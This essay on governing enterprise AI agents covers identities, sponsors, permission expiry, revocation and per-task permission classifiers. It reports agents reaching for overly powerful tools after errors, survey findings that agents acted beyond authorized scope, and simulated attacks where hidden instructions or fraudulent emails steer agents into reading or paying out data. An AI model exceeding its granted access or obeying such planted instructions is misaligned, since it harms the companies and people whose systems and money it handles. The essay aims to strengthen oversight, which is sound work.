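A company has to record its employees to pay them, but nothing similar forces it to record its agents. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organizations had unknown AI agents in their systems. In another of its surveys, only 15% of organizations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

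Software can create the missing record when someone builds an agent. Microsoft's agent identities work this way on several of its platforms. They became generally available in April 2026, according to *Control 2.26*, a guide for administrators. Microsoft requires each identity to have at least one sponsor, while technical owners are optional. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose, retirement and access reviews, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Ruth would be the sponsor of her invoice agent, and someone in IT could be its owner.

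Access can come with an end date. Microsoft describes bundles of permissions that an agent, its sponsor or an administrator can request. As the end date approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can ask for an extension, which may require new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access.

Lagonsin reports that 26% of organizations in Illumio's survey were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision. Letting software revoke access is fairly safe in most offices, but letting one agent approve another's request for more access removes the person who might have asked why the access was needed.

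Microsoft's agents inherit starting permissions from a template called a blueprint. Like an employee role, a blueprint saves work but also spreads mistakes. Agents in the same project on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, share one identity until someone publishes them. If one agent reads invoices and another edits bank details, the shared identity needs both permissions, so the invoice reader can edit bank details too.

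The number of agents is a bigger obstacle. Microsoft expects organizations to have thousands or even millions of agents, too many for manual oversight, but also wants each one to have a human sponsor. In a company with 100,000 agents and 500 sponsors, each sponsor would have 200 agents to review. Spending one minute on each would take more than three hours per review, and a minute isn't long enough to find out what an agent does. If copies of an agent exist for only a few minutes, it makes more sense to register their common design once and give each copy temporary access for its own task.

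Writing down a purpose is harder than naming a sponsor. Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, says in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) that companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Registration also covers only access that somebody granted, so no joiner-mover-leaver process can detect an agent using a password it found in a file.

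### When an agent's work changes

Ruth's agent starts by listing overdue invoices. In March she asks it to email the suppliers, so it gets access to the team's mailbox. In May she has it correct some bank details, so it gets permission to edit supplier records. By June it is only listing invoices again, but it can still use the mailbox and edit the records. It has accumulated permissions much as Ruth did, but in three months instead of several years, and no personnel record shows that its work changed.

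A company could treat every new task or tool as a transfer and remove any access the new work doesn't require. In one respect this is easier than with people. An agent rarely needs a handover period, because it has no former colleagues who keep asking for help with its old work. For example, if an agent needs a mailbox only to send a set of emails, the company can remove its access as soon as it has sent them.

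An agent's access needs can change during a task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that users usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. Both produce the report, but the second also discloses the records to another organization. Permission for one plan therefore doesn't necessarily cover the other. Unlike an employee's move to a new job, the change of plan involves no transfer request from a manager.

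Tools can change after someone has approved them. A spreadsheet tool that could only read files in April might be able to delete them in May. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that ties each permission to a signed version of the tool, so that the permission stops working if the tool's definition changes. The equivalent for employees would be rechecking everyone's access whenever an application gained a new function, which few companies could do by hand.

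A new model version is harder to fit into the employee procedure because the agent's task and permissions stay the same, but its behaviour may change. Pirch and colleagues explain that the same written instructions can lead to different actions depending on the model and the context. Replacing the model is a little like having a stranger take over Ruth's job and login on the same day. The company should test the agent again and have its sponsor reconfirm its access.

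Instructions can also change gradually through everyday use. Many agents store users' preferences and apply them later. Ding and colleagues cite research on how routine interactions can weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. Their example is a preference for fast checkout that gradually leads the agent to skip confirmation on purchases. An access review wouldn't detect this, because the agent always had permission to buy things. Someone would also have to review what the agent has stored.

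### When the task ends or the owner leaves

Many agents have a clearer end to their work than a transferred employee does. If someone creates an agent to sort one batch of files, its access can end when it finishes. Yet companies often forget to revoke access for agents that never reached regular use. Cequence, a security company, reports that organizations had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their AI agent trials. It says many of these agents left working credentials behind, but gives no figure.

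Microsoft is testing an inactivity rule as a backup. It notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. The year between disabling and deletion leaves time to restore an agent that does an annual job. But Ruth's invoice agent, like her nightly program, would stay active even if everyone stopped reading its lists. Microsoft is also testing a requirement that sponsors periodically reconfirm they still need an agent, which would catch an agent like Ruth's if they answered honestly.

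Disabling an agent may not stop everything it started. A token is a digital pass that lets its holder use an application, often without signing in again, and some tokens keep working after the agent has shut down. The agent may also have started other agents, and Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after the main agent changes its plan. They also note that a message waiting to be sent can outlast the approval for sending it. The company therefore has to cancel the agent's tokens, stop any agents it started and delete its unsent messages.

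Delay is more harmful with agents because they act quickly. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, which found that detecting and responding to insider incidents involving agents took an average of 15 hours. An agent that performs one action a second would complete 54,000 actions in that time, and 86,400 within the 24-hour deadlines that some organizations set for departing employees.

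Researchers have proposed limits that suit this speed better. Ding and colleagues describe one design in which an agent's access expires within a fixed time unless the agent that created it keeps signalling that it is still running. Another design limits how many unauthorized actions an agent can take after its access is revoked. A limit of 100 actions would hold whether the agent reached it in a minute or a week.

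When Ruth leaves the company, Microsoft's system makes her manager the sponsor of her agents. This is better than what happens with many service accounts, which can run for years with no one responsible for them. But the manager may never have heard of the agents and could approve them all to avoid breaking something. The company could give the manager 30 days to confirm each agent's purpose and suspend any that nobody claims.

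If an agent signs in as Ruth, closing her account should stop the agent and any work it does that her colleagues rely on. Her colleagues should give a useful agent its own identity before she leaves. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system for agents with several users. It keeps an agent's access in place as long as at least one independent authorization for it remains valid. Ruth's departure would end her authorization without cutting off a colleague who had a separate one.

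### What an agent remembers

An employer can't erase what someone like Jérôme Kerviel knows. It can, in principle, delete an agent's memory, but Ding and colleagues explain that deleting the original record of a fact may leave copies in logs, summaries, search indexes, shared memories and procedures that the agent has learned.

Suppose Ruth lets an agent read the old invoice archive for one day, and the agent stores a summary that includes suppliers' bank details. The company removes the agent's access on time, but the agent can still repeat the bank details months later, and someone reviewing its permissions would find nothing wrong. The data stolen from Desjardins had ended up outside its access controls in a similar way.

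Consent can expire in the same way. If Ruth allows an agent to read her mailbox while she is on holiday, she probably doesn't expect it to use what it learned there a year later. Whoever grants the access should also decide how long the agent may keep the information. That limit is easier to enforce if the agent labels each stored item with its source, because the company can then find everything that came from the mailbox.

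Restoring an agent from a backup complicates the clean-up, because the agent may resend a payment it has already made or reuse an approval it has already used up. Ding and colleagues recommend recording irreversible actions so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them.

### How little research covers revocation

*Always-On Agents* surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on information or permissions kept from earlier interactions. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by topic and found that only 72 (17%) dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. This was the lowest share among the six properties they tracked. The works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them while an agent is running or let them expire with age.

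The 17% depends on which works the survey included. Many were about storing and retrieving memories, and a test of an agent's recall would not necessarily discuss permissions. But the researchers searched specifically for work on authority, deletion and recovery, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it. They call their counts scoping estimates. When a second person classified a sample of 236 works, agreement on these properties was 0.74, which is high enough to trust the general pattern but not small differences.

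The shortage of published methods for revocation is more informative than the 17%. Commercial features such as Microsoft's expiring access already fill part of this gap, but they mostly control an agent's account. Ding and colleagues found that even the research with the strongest controls on credentials and tools barely addressed the stored memories that lead an agent to choose one action over another.

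### What organizations report doing

Security companies have sponsored several surveys on how organizations manage agents. Zorz and Lagonsin report the results of Illumio's survey, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* covers Rubrik's. Cequence published its own with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. SailPoint's survey, which appeared in TechRadar's *Love and hate*, is the second smallest, after Cequence's.

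| Sponsor | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | 70% let AI take actions that needed human approval a year earlier; 49% can audit every agent action |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees | 33% give agents only the access they need; 34% check authorization when an agent attempts an action |
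| Rubrik | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | 23% have full visibility of their agents |
| SailPoint | 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities | Nearly half of IT teams don't fully know what their agents access |

Illumio's 70% includes any organization that lets agents make some decisions a person used to approve, trivial or serious, so it doesn't mean that 70% let agents do everything without human approval. If 70% have done this and 51% can't audit every action, at least 21% must be in both groups. Those organizations have removed a human check and can't reconstruct everything their agents did.

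Answers to Illumio's survey also varied with the wording of the question. 84% said they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action. At least 35% of organizations therefore claimed visibility but couldn't trace every action.

Cequence's results contain a similar contradiction. Among its respondents, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced least privilege, while two-thirds gave agents broad standing access. At least 61% must therefore have been confident without enforcing least privilege. The 33% is more credible than the 94% because it describes company policy, which executives should know. TechInformed adds that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorized access, including 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organization.

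All four sponsors sell products for the problems their surveys describe, and their samples may overrepresent organizations that worry about agents or use many of them. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. Still, many respondents admitted to gaps in their own controls with no obvious reason to make themselves look worse, which suggests that such gaps are common.

### Employee, insider or untrusted user

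In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as insider risks (Nadella, 2026). His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control; he doesn't assume that models are malicious. He wants companies to give models an identity, limit their privileges, record their actions and be able to stop them mid-task. He wants the controls to sit outside the model so that it can't change them.

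Nadella's essay supports strong limits more than copying personnel procedures, and it doesn't discuss access reviews or changes of role. He came closer to comparing agents to employees at an event in Sydney in November. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), he said that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has.

Companies that sell identity software go further. AIwire (2025) reports that SailPoint recommends governing agents like human users while recognizing them as a distinct type of identity. Microsoft's documentation also describes managing agents' access in much the same way as people's. This is convenient for customers because they already have the software and staff, and vendors can profit by selling existing products for a new purpose.

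Pirch and colleagues prefer a comparison with operating systems, treating the agent as an untrusted user whose every request must pass through software that can refuse it. The operating system checks a user's thousandth request as strictly as the first, whereas employees usually earn more freedom with experience. Constant checking suits agents better, because a good record under one model version may be weak evidence of how the next will behave.

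Zhou and Zhang's analysis is also a reason not to use human roles to decide what an agent may do. The access an agent needs depends on its task and the plan it chooses, so a role built around a whole job is too broad. Software that starts an agent for one task can often request access for that task alone.

The employee comparison is much more useful for deciding who is responsible for an agent and when it should stop than for setting its permissions. The company's register could list Ruth's invoice agent all year, with her name and an end date, while the agent has permission to read invoices for only ten minutes each Monday.

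## Keeping an agent's permissions small across many tasks

Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a day, and each requires one permission it doesn't yet have. If nobody removes any, the agent holds 1,800 permissions after 90 days, though its current task needs only a handful. A reviewer would need just over four hours to check this one agent at 8.25 seconds per permission, the average pace of the students who reviewed an invented department.

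Real agents would often reuse permissions. If only one task in ten required a new one, the agent would hold 180 after 90 days, and the review would take 25 minutes. A company with 100 such agents would still need about 41 hours of reviewing every three months, and reviewers as accurate as the students would miss about a quarter of the excess permissions.

Removing each permission when its task ends avoids most of this work. By day 90 in the first example, the 1,800 permissions have been in force for an average of 45 days each, totaling 81,000 days of access. If each had lasted only for a ten-minute task, the total would be 12.5 days. But somebody then has to decide which permissions each task requires, 20 times a day for each agent, so researchers have tried to automate that decision.

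### Computing permissions for each task

When Ruth asks for a list of overdue invoices, software outside the agent can read her request and predict which permissions the task needs. A credential service then gives the agent those permissions and withdraws them when the task ends or runs out of time. The agent never holds permission to approve payments, so neither a mistake nor an attacker can make it approve one.

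In September 2026, Noyan evaluated a system that grants a permission only if three layers allow it. A role limits which permissions any agent in a department may have, a classifier predicts which ones the task needs, and a set of rules forbids dangerous combinations. Noyan tested the system on 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictitious company. Each request was labeled with the permissions it required, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending external email.

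Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent holding all 15 has a score of 31. The classifier was a small language model, trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100.

| Layers in use | Risk-weighted access removed |
|---|---|
| Role | 27.9% |
| Role and classifier | 84.4% |
| Role, classifier and forbidden combinations | 84.4% |

The classifier's 84.4% reduction is close to the limit, because some of the access was necessary. Noyan's averages imply that the necessary permissions it granted had a weight of about 4.4 per task, so even a perfect classifier could have removed at most 86%. The role alone left up to 18 units of unneeded access per task, while the classifier left about half a unit. Most companies already have roles, so the more relevant figure for them is 78.3%, the share of the access left by roles that the classifier removed.

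The system also withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a practical system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary. No version of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted unneeded access in 42%.

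At a 23% failure rate, four or five of the agent's 20 daily tasks would stop or require a request for more access. If its owner granted a permanent permission each time, the agent could accumulate about 410 in 90 days. Permissions that people add by hand therefore need an end date too.

Defining permissions better may help more than improving the classifier. Permission to read the database alone accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan recommends splitting it by sensitivity. In another test, replacing the classifier's decisions on external email with a fixed list of approved recipients reduced the share of tasks lacking a permission from 21% to 18% before the role limits applied.

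### Whether it helps that tasks arrive as text

Noyan argues that agents are the first users for whom least privilege can be enforced task by task, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Adjusting a person's access for every task takes too long. A classifier should need well under a second to do this for an agent, although Noyan didn't measure its speed.

The argument about cost is convincing. Much of Ruth's work also arrives as text, in emails and support tickets, but she decides what to do with it as the day goes on. An agent usually waits for a request before it starts, so software can set the agent's access when the request arrives.

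However, a request usually describes a goal, not the access required to reach it. "Sort out the Hansen invoice" could mean reading, correcting or paying it. The requests in the test were clearer, since each had a known list of necessary permissions. A language model had written them and based the correct answers on the company's written policy. The classifier also chose among only 15 permissions, while the financial company that Kern and colleagues studied had almost 291,000. Because the classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, nobody knows how it would handle a new department.

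The evaluation therefore supports the claim when requests are clear and the list of permissions is short. A company could start with what Noyan calls observe-only mode, in which the classifier only records what it would have withheld. The company can then learn how often the classifier's mistakes would have interrupted someone's work, without causing any interruptions.

### Wrong descriptions and changing plans

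Suppose Ruth forwards her agent a supplier's email asking for a change of bank details, and adds "please deal with this". If the classifier treats the email as part of the task, it may grant permission to edit supplier records. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if someone manipulated the description. All 600 test requests were legitimate, so the evaluation does not show how often this would happen.

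Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from information that would expand what it may do. If Ruth has allowed the agent to send a report to a partner, it can look up the partner's address in a trusted directory. Copying in somebody else because of an instruction in a document would be a new disclosure, which needs approval from someone entitled to give it. Software should therefore compute permissions from Ruth's own words and ask her about anything that a forwarded document adds. This doesn't help when Ruth's own request is wrong, but the role still limits the damage.

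On a long task, an agent may not know what access it needs until it has started. An agent looking for a missing payment might discover after an hour that the supplier's account number is wrong. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for exploration. The agent then looks for a plan that fits its current permissions and requests more only if it can't find one. Here, it would start with permission to read payments and later ask to edit only that supplier's record.

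Staged access works best when exploration is harmless. Reading a payment record changes nothing, but an agent that explores personnel files sees the salaries, and changing its access later can't undo that.

### Showing an agent the cost of access

An agent can often complete a task in several ways that require different amounts of access. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed charging agents for access and showing them the price while they are still planning. An agent would permanently hold a few permissions and borrow others from a list its owner had approved. Each loan would have a time limit and draw on a budget that refills gradually.

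The price per minute is the total weight of the borrowed permissions times a danger multiplier. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other users' access. The multiplier rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. If the current session has involved a share *φ* of these three elements, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *φ*), which is 1.5 for one element and 3 for two. Software outside the agent always refuses a request that would add the third.

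In the proposal's example, a coding agent has to repair a public software project and has already read comments that anyone could have written. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because changes to a public project are visible outside it. An agent that diagnoses the fault first and then requests write access for only six minutes uses 93 units in total, including a small addition for a repeated request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

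The budget also limits how much access can accumulate. With the example's capacity of 600 units and refill of 5 per minute, an agent can use at most 7,800 units in a day, enough for 130 hours of read access added up over all its borrowed permissions. By comparison, the agent with 1,800 standing permissions has 43,200 hours of access every day.

Limiting how many hours an agent holds a permission does little against quick, irreversible harm, because an agent can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid such actions or require approval for each one. Their numbers come from a simulation with parameters they chose for illustration, so the example shows how the system would work but isn't evidence of how well it would work.

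Privilege creep could also return through the agent's permanent permissions, since an owner may add any permission the agent keeps borrowing. According to the proposal, additions that are each reasonable can still add up to too much access. The system would also suggest removing unused permanent permissions, but the owner has to approve removals too.

### How often agents choose a tool that is too powerful

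Showing agents the price of access is useful only if they would otherwise use more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which Parkinson and colleagues cite, used 544 simulated scenarios and found that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases.

In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the ordinary personnel software, write directly to the employee database, or use a master login that can change every company directory. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has up to five turns to finish. Yang and colleagues counted the agent as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all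 three ordinary ones.

Rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, to under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 usually chose a powerful tool only after ordinary tools had failed. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. System administrators similarly tried one setting after another until a user could get in.

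The 30% figure therefore does not apply to everyday work, where most tools succeed the first time. In a later experiment in which no tools failed, two Qwen3 models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Companies have also moved to newer models since the study, and the eleven models tested already differed widely.

General safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training, and the rate of these choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training models specifically to choose less powerful tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

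The later experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), tested the central idea of the October proposal by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The researchers labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce any restrictions. In some runs they also instructed the model to use the least powerful tool and to retry after a failure. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose early use of powerful tools fell the most with labels alone.

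| Outcome | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool only after trying all ordinary ones | 38.8% | 53.9% | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Didn't finish | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools, mostly because the agent used them later instead. It tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction to retry had a larger effect on how the task ended.

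Control labels that gave response times instead of access didn't reduce early use of powerful tools by any model, so the content of the labels mattered. The labels didn't have to be exact, though, since most of the benefit remained in a smaller test on two models when 30% of the label values were random.

Even under the best conditions, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the five, but its result is more reassuring because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure. Labels and instructions are worth adding because they take little effort, but a company that doesn't want an agent to use a master login shouldn't give it one.

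### Predicting what a user would allow

Software can also learn from a user's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States which data an imaginary assistant could share with other tools. People could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that one time. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their other answers, what they said about themselves, and the choices of people with similar preferences.

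The model predicted people's decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and wrongly denied 14.8% of those that people had allowed. People allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so granting every request, including those people wanted to refuse, would have been right 69% of the time. With no earlier decisions to learn from, the model was right 66.9% of the time.

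When the model answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only about a quarter of the requests. For an agent that makes 20 requests a day, the model would decide about five and leave 15 to the user. Over 90 days it would make about 26 mistakes, compared with about 270 if it decided every request.

Those estimates are probably optimistic, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers applied to one time only, and people who want to decide again next time are presumably harder to predict. Accuracy also fell where mistakes matter more, from 100% for hobbies to 59.1% for payment details, mostly because the model refused access that people would have granted.

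A more basic problem is that people often allow more than a task requires. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. It is therefore better to determine what a task requires in some other way, then use predicted preferences to refuse any of that access the user wouldn't want to give.

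### Approval prompts

All of these methods leave some decisions to people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

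Users who approve most requests get little practice at refusing. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day and approves 93 refuses only seven, and a dangerous request would probably look much like the ones they approved. As in access reviews, though, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Some users skip approval prompts altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often.

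Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that blocks risky actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares auto mode with manual review in a study with 1,053 paid testers, in simulated attacks, and in real sessions, and reports that auto mode did at least as well on every measure.

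Anthropic benefits when its agent can work longer without interruption, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. The comparison was also with an average user clicking through prompts, a low standard but the right one for most companies, because their employees are likely to approve requests the same way.

Fewer approval requests, each covering a larger decision, should also help. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related operations and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Ruth could approve "correct the bank details of these three suppliers today" once, instead of answering a prompt for every field the agent edits. The request should show what extra access she would be granting and whether the agent could do the task with less.

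### Permissions that are dangerous together

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations even if every decision is correct. The agent with 1,800 permissions has about 1.6 million pairs of them. Checking them all at 8.25 seconds per pair would take more than 3,700 hours, so a company has to define the dangerous combinations in advance and use software to look for them.

Some combinations of permissions are spread over several agents. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and adds requested changes to a list, a second updates bank details from that list, and a third pays approved invoices. Each needs its permissions, and none can both change bank details and pay. But a request in a fraudulent email could pass through all three and result in a payment to the wrong account.

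*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient because an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. A reviewer who checks only what the first agent can open will miss this, so Parisel would also check what it can cause other agents to do.

Parisel maps which agents can influence which others. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map leaves out pairs whose combined access doesn't reach far enough across the company's systems to matter. A reviewer can follow the arrows to see which permissions an agent might use indirectly and look for dangerous combinations among them.

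Parisel illustrates this theoretical method with an example but does not test it in a company. An arrow on the map means that influence is possible, not that it has occurred. If all of a company's agents share a chat channel, the map could connect nearly everything unless the company sets a high threshold for what matters. The map is probably most useful for finding the few agents that can approve access or start other agents' work.

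Limits on quantities can fail in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Retrying a purchase after a timeout can have the same result if the first attempt went through. The solution is to have agents reserve each purchase in a shared record before making it.

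Rules against combining certain permissions also have to apply at the right time. Noyan tested what happens if the classifier fails and the rules remove one permission from each forbidden pair before a task starts. In the three departments affected, this reduced risk-weighted access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. For example, 28 of the data department's 90 tasks lost web access because the department's role also included reading uploaded files, which none of those tasks required. Checking for a forbidden pair only when an agent tries to use the second permission would have allowed 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, though Noyan didn't test this in operation.

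Such a check also needs a record of what the agent has read, because an agent can publish private data after losing access to it. Parkinson and colleagues propose software that records what kinds of data a session has involved. In their simulated attack, a hidden instruction leads an agent to read eight private collections of code, and the software blocks it from publishing anything, even after its read access has ended. If an agent carries memories from one task to the next, this record would have to carry over too, or the protection would end with the session.

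### What to expire, log and review

For the agent with 20 tasks a day, software can end the following without asking anyone:

- permissions for a task, when the task ends or reaches its time limit
- extra permissions that someone granted during a task
- approvals, once the operations they covered are complete
- access that the agent passed on to other agents for the task

The company should log enough to reconstruct each decision and improve the next one:

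- the user's request, the permissions that the software computed from it, and the ones that the agent used
- every refusal and every request for more access, with the name of whoever approved it
- each switch to a more powerful tool after an error
- the sensitive or untrusted data that the agent has read, for as long as it remembers them
- payments, messages and other actions whose outcome is still unknown

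People should keep the decisions that are rare or hard to undo:

- the most access that each type of agent may ever have
- any addition to an agent's permanent permissions
- the list of forbidden combinations and exceptions to it
- large payments, deletions and new disclosures outside the company
- whether an agent may approve access for others or start their work
- a random sample of completed tasks, since the four hours needed to glance at 1,800 permissions would be enough to examine about 50 tasks for five minutes each
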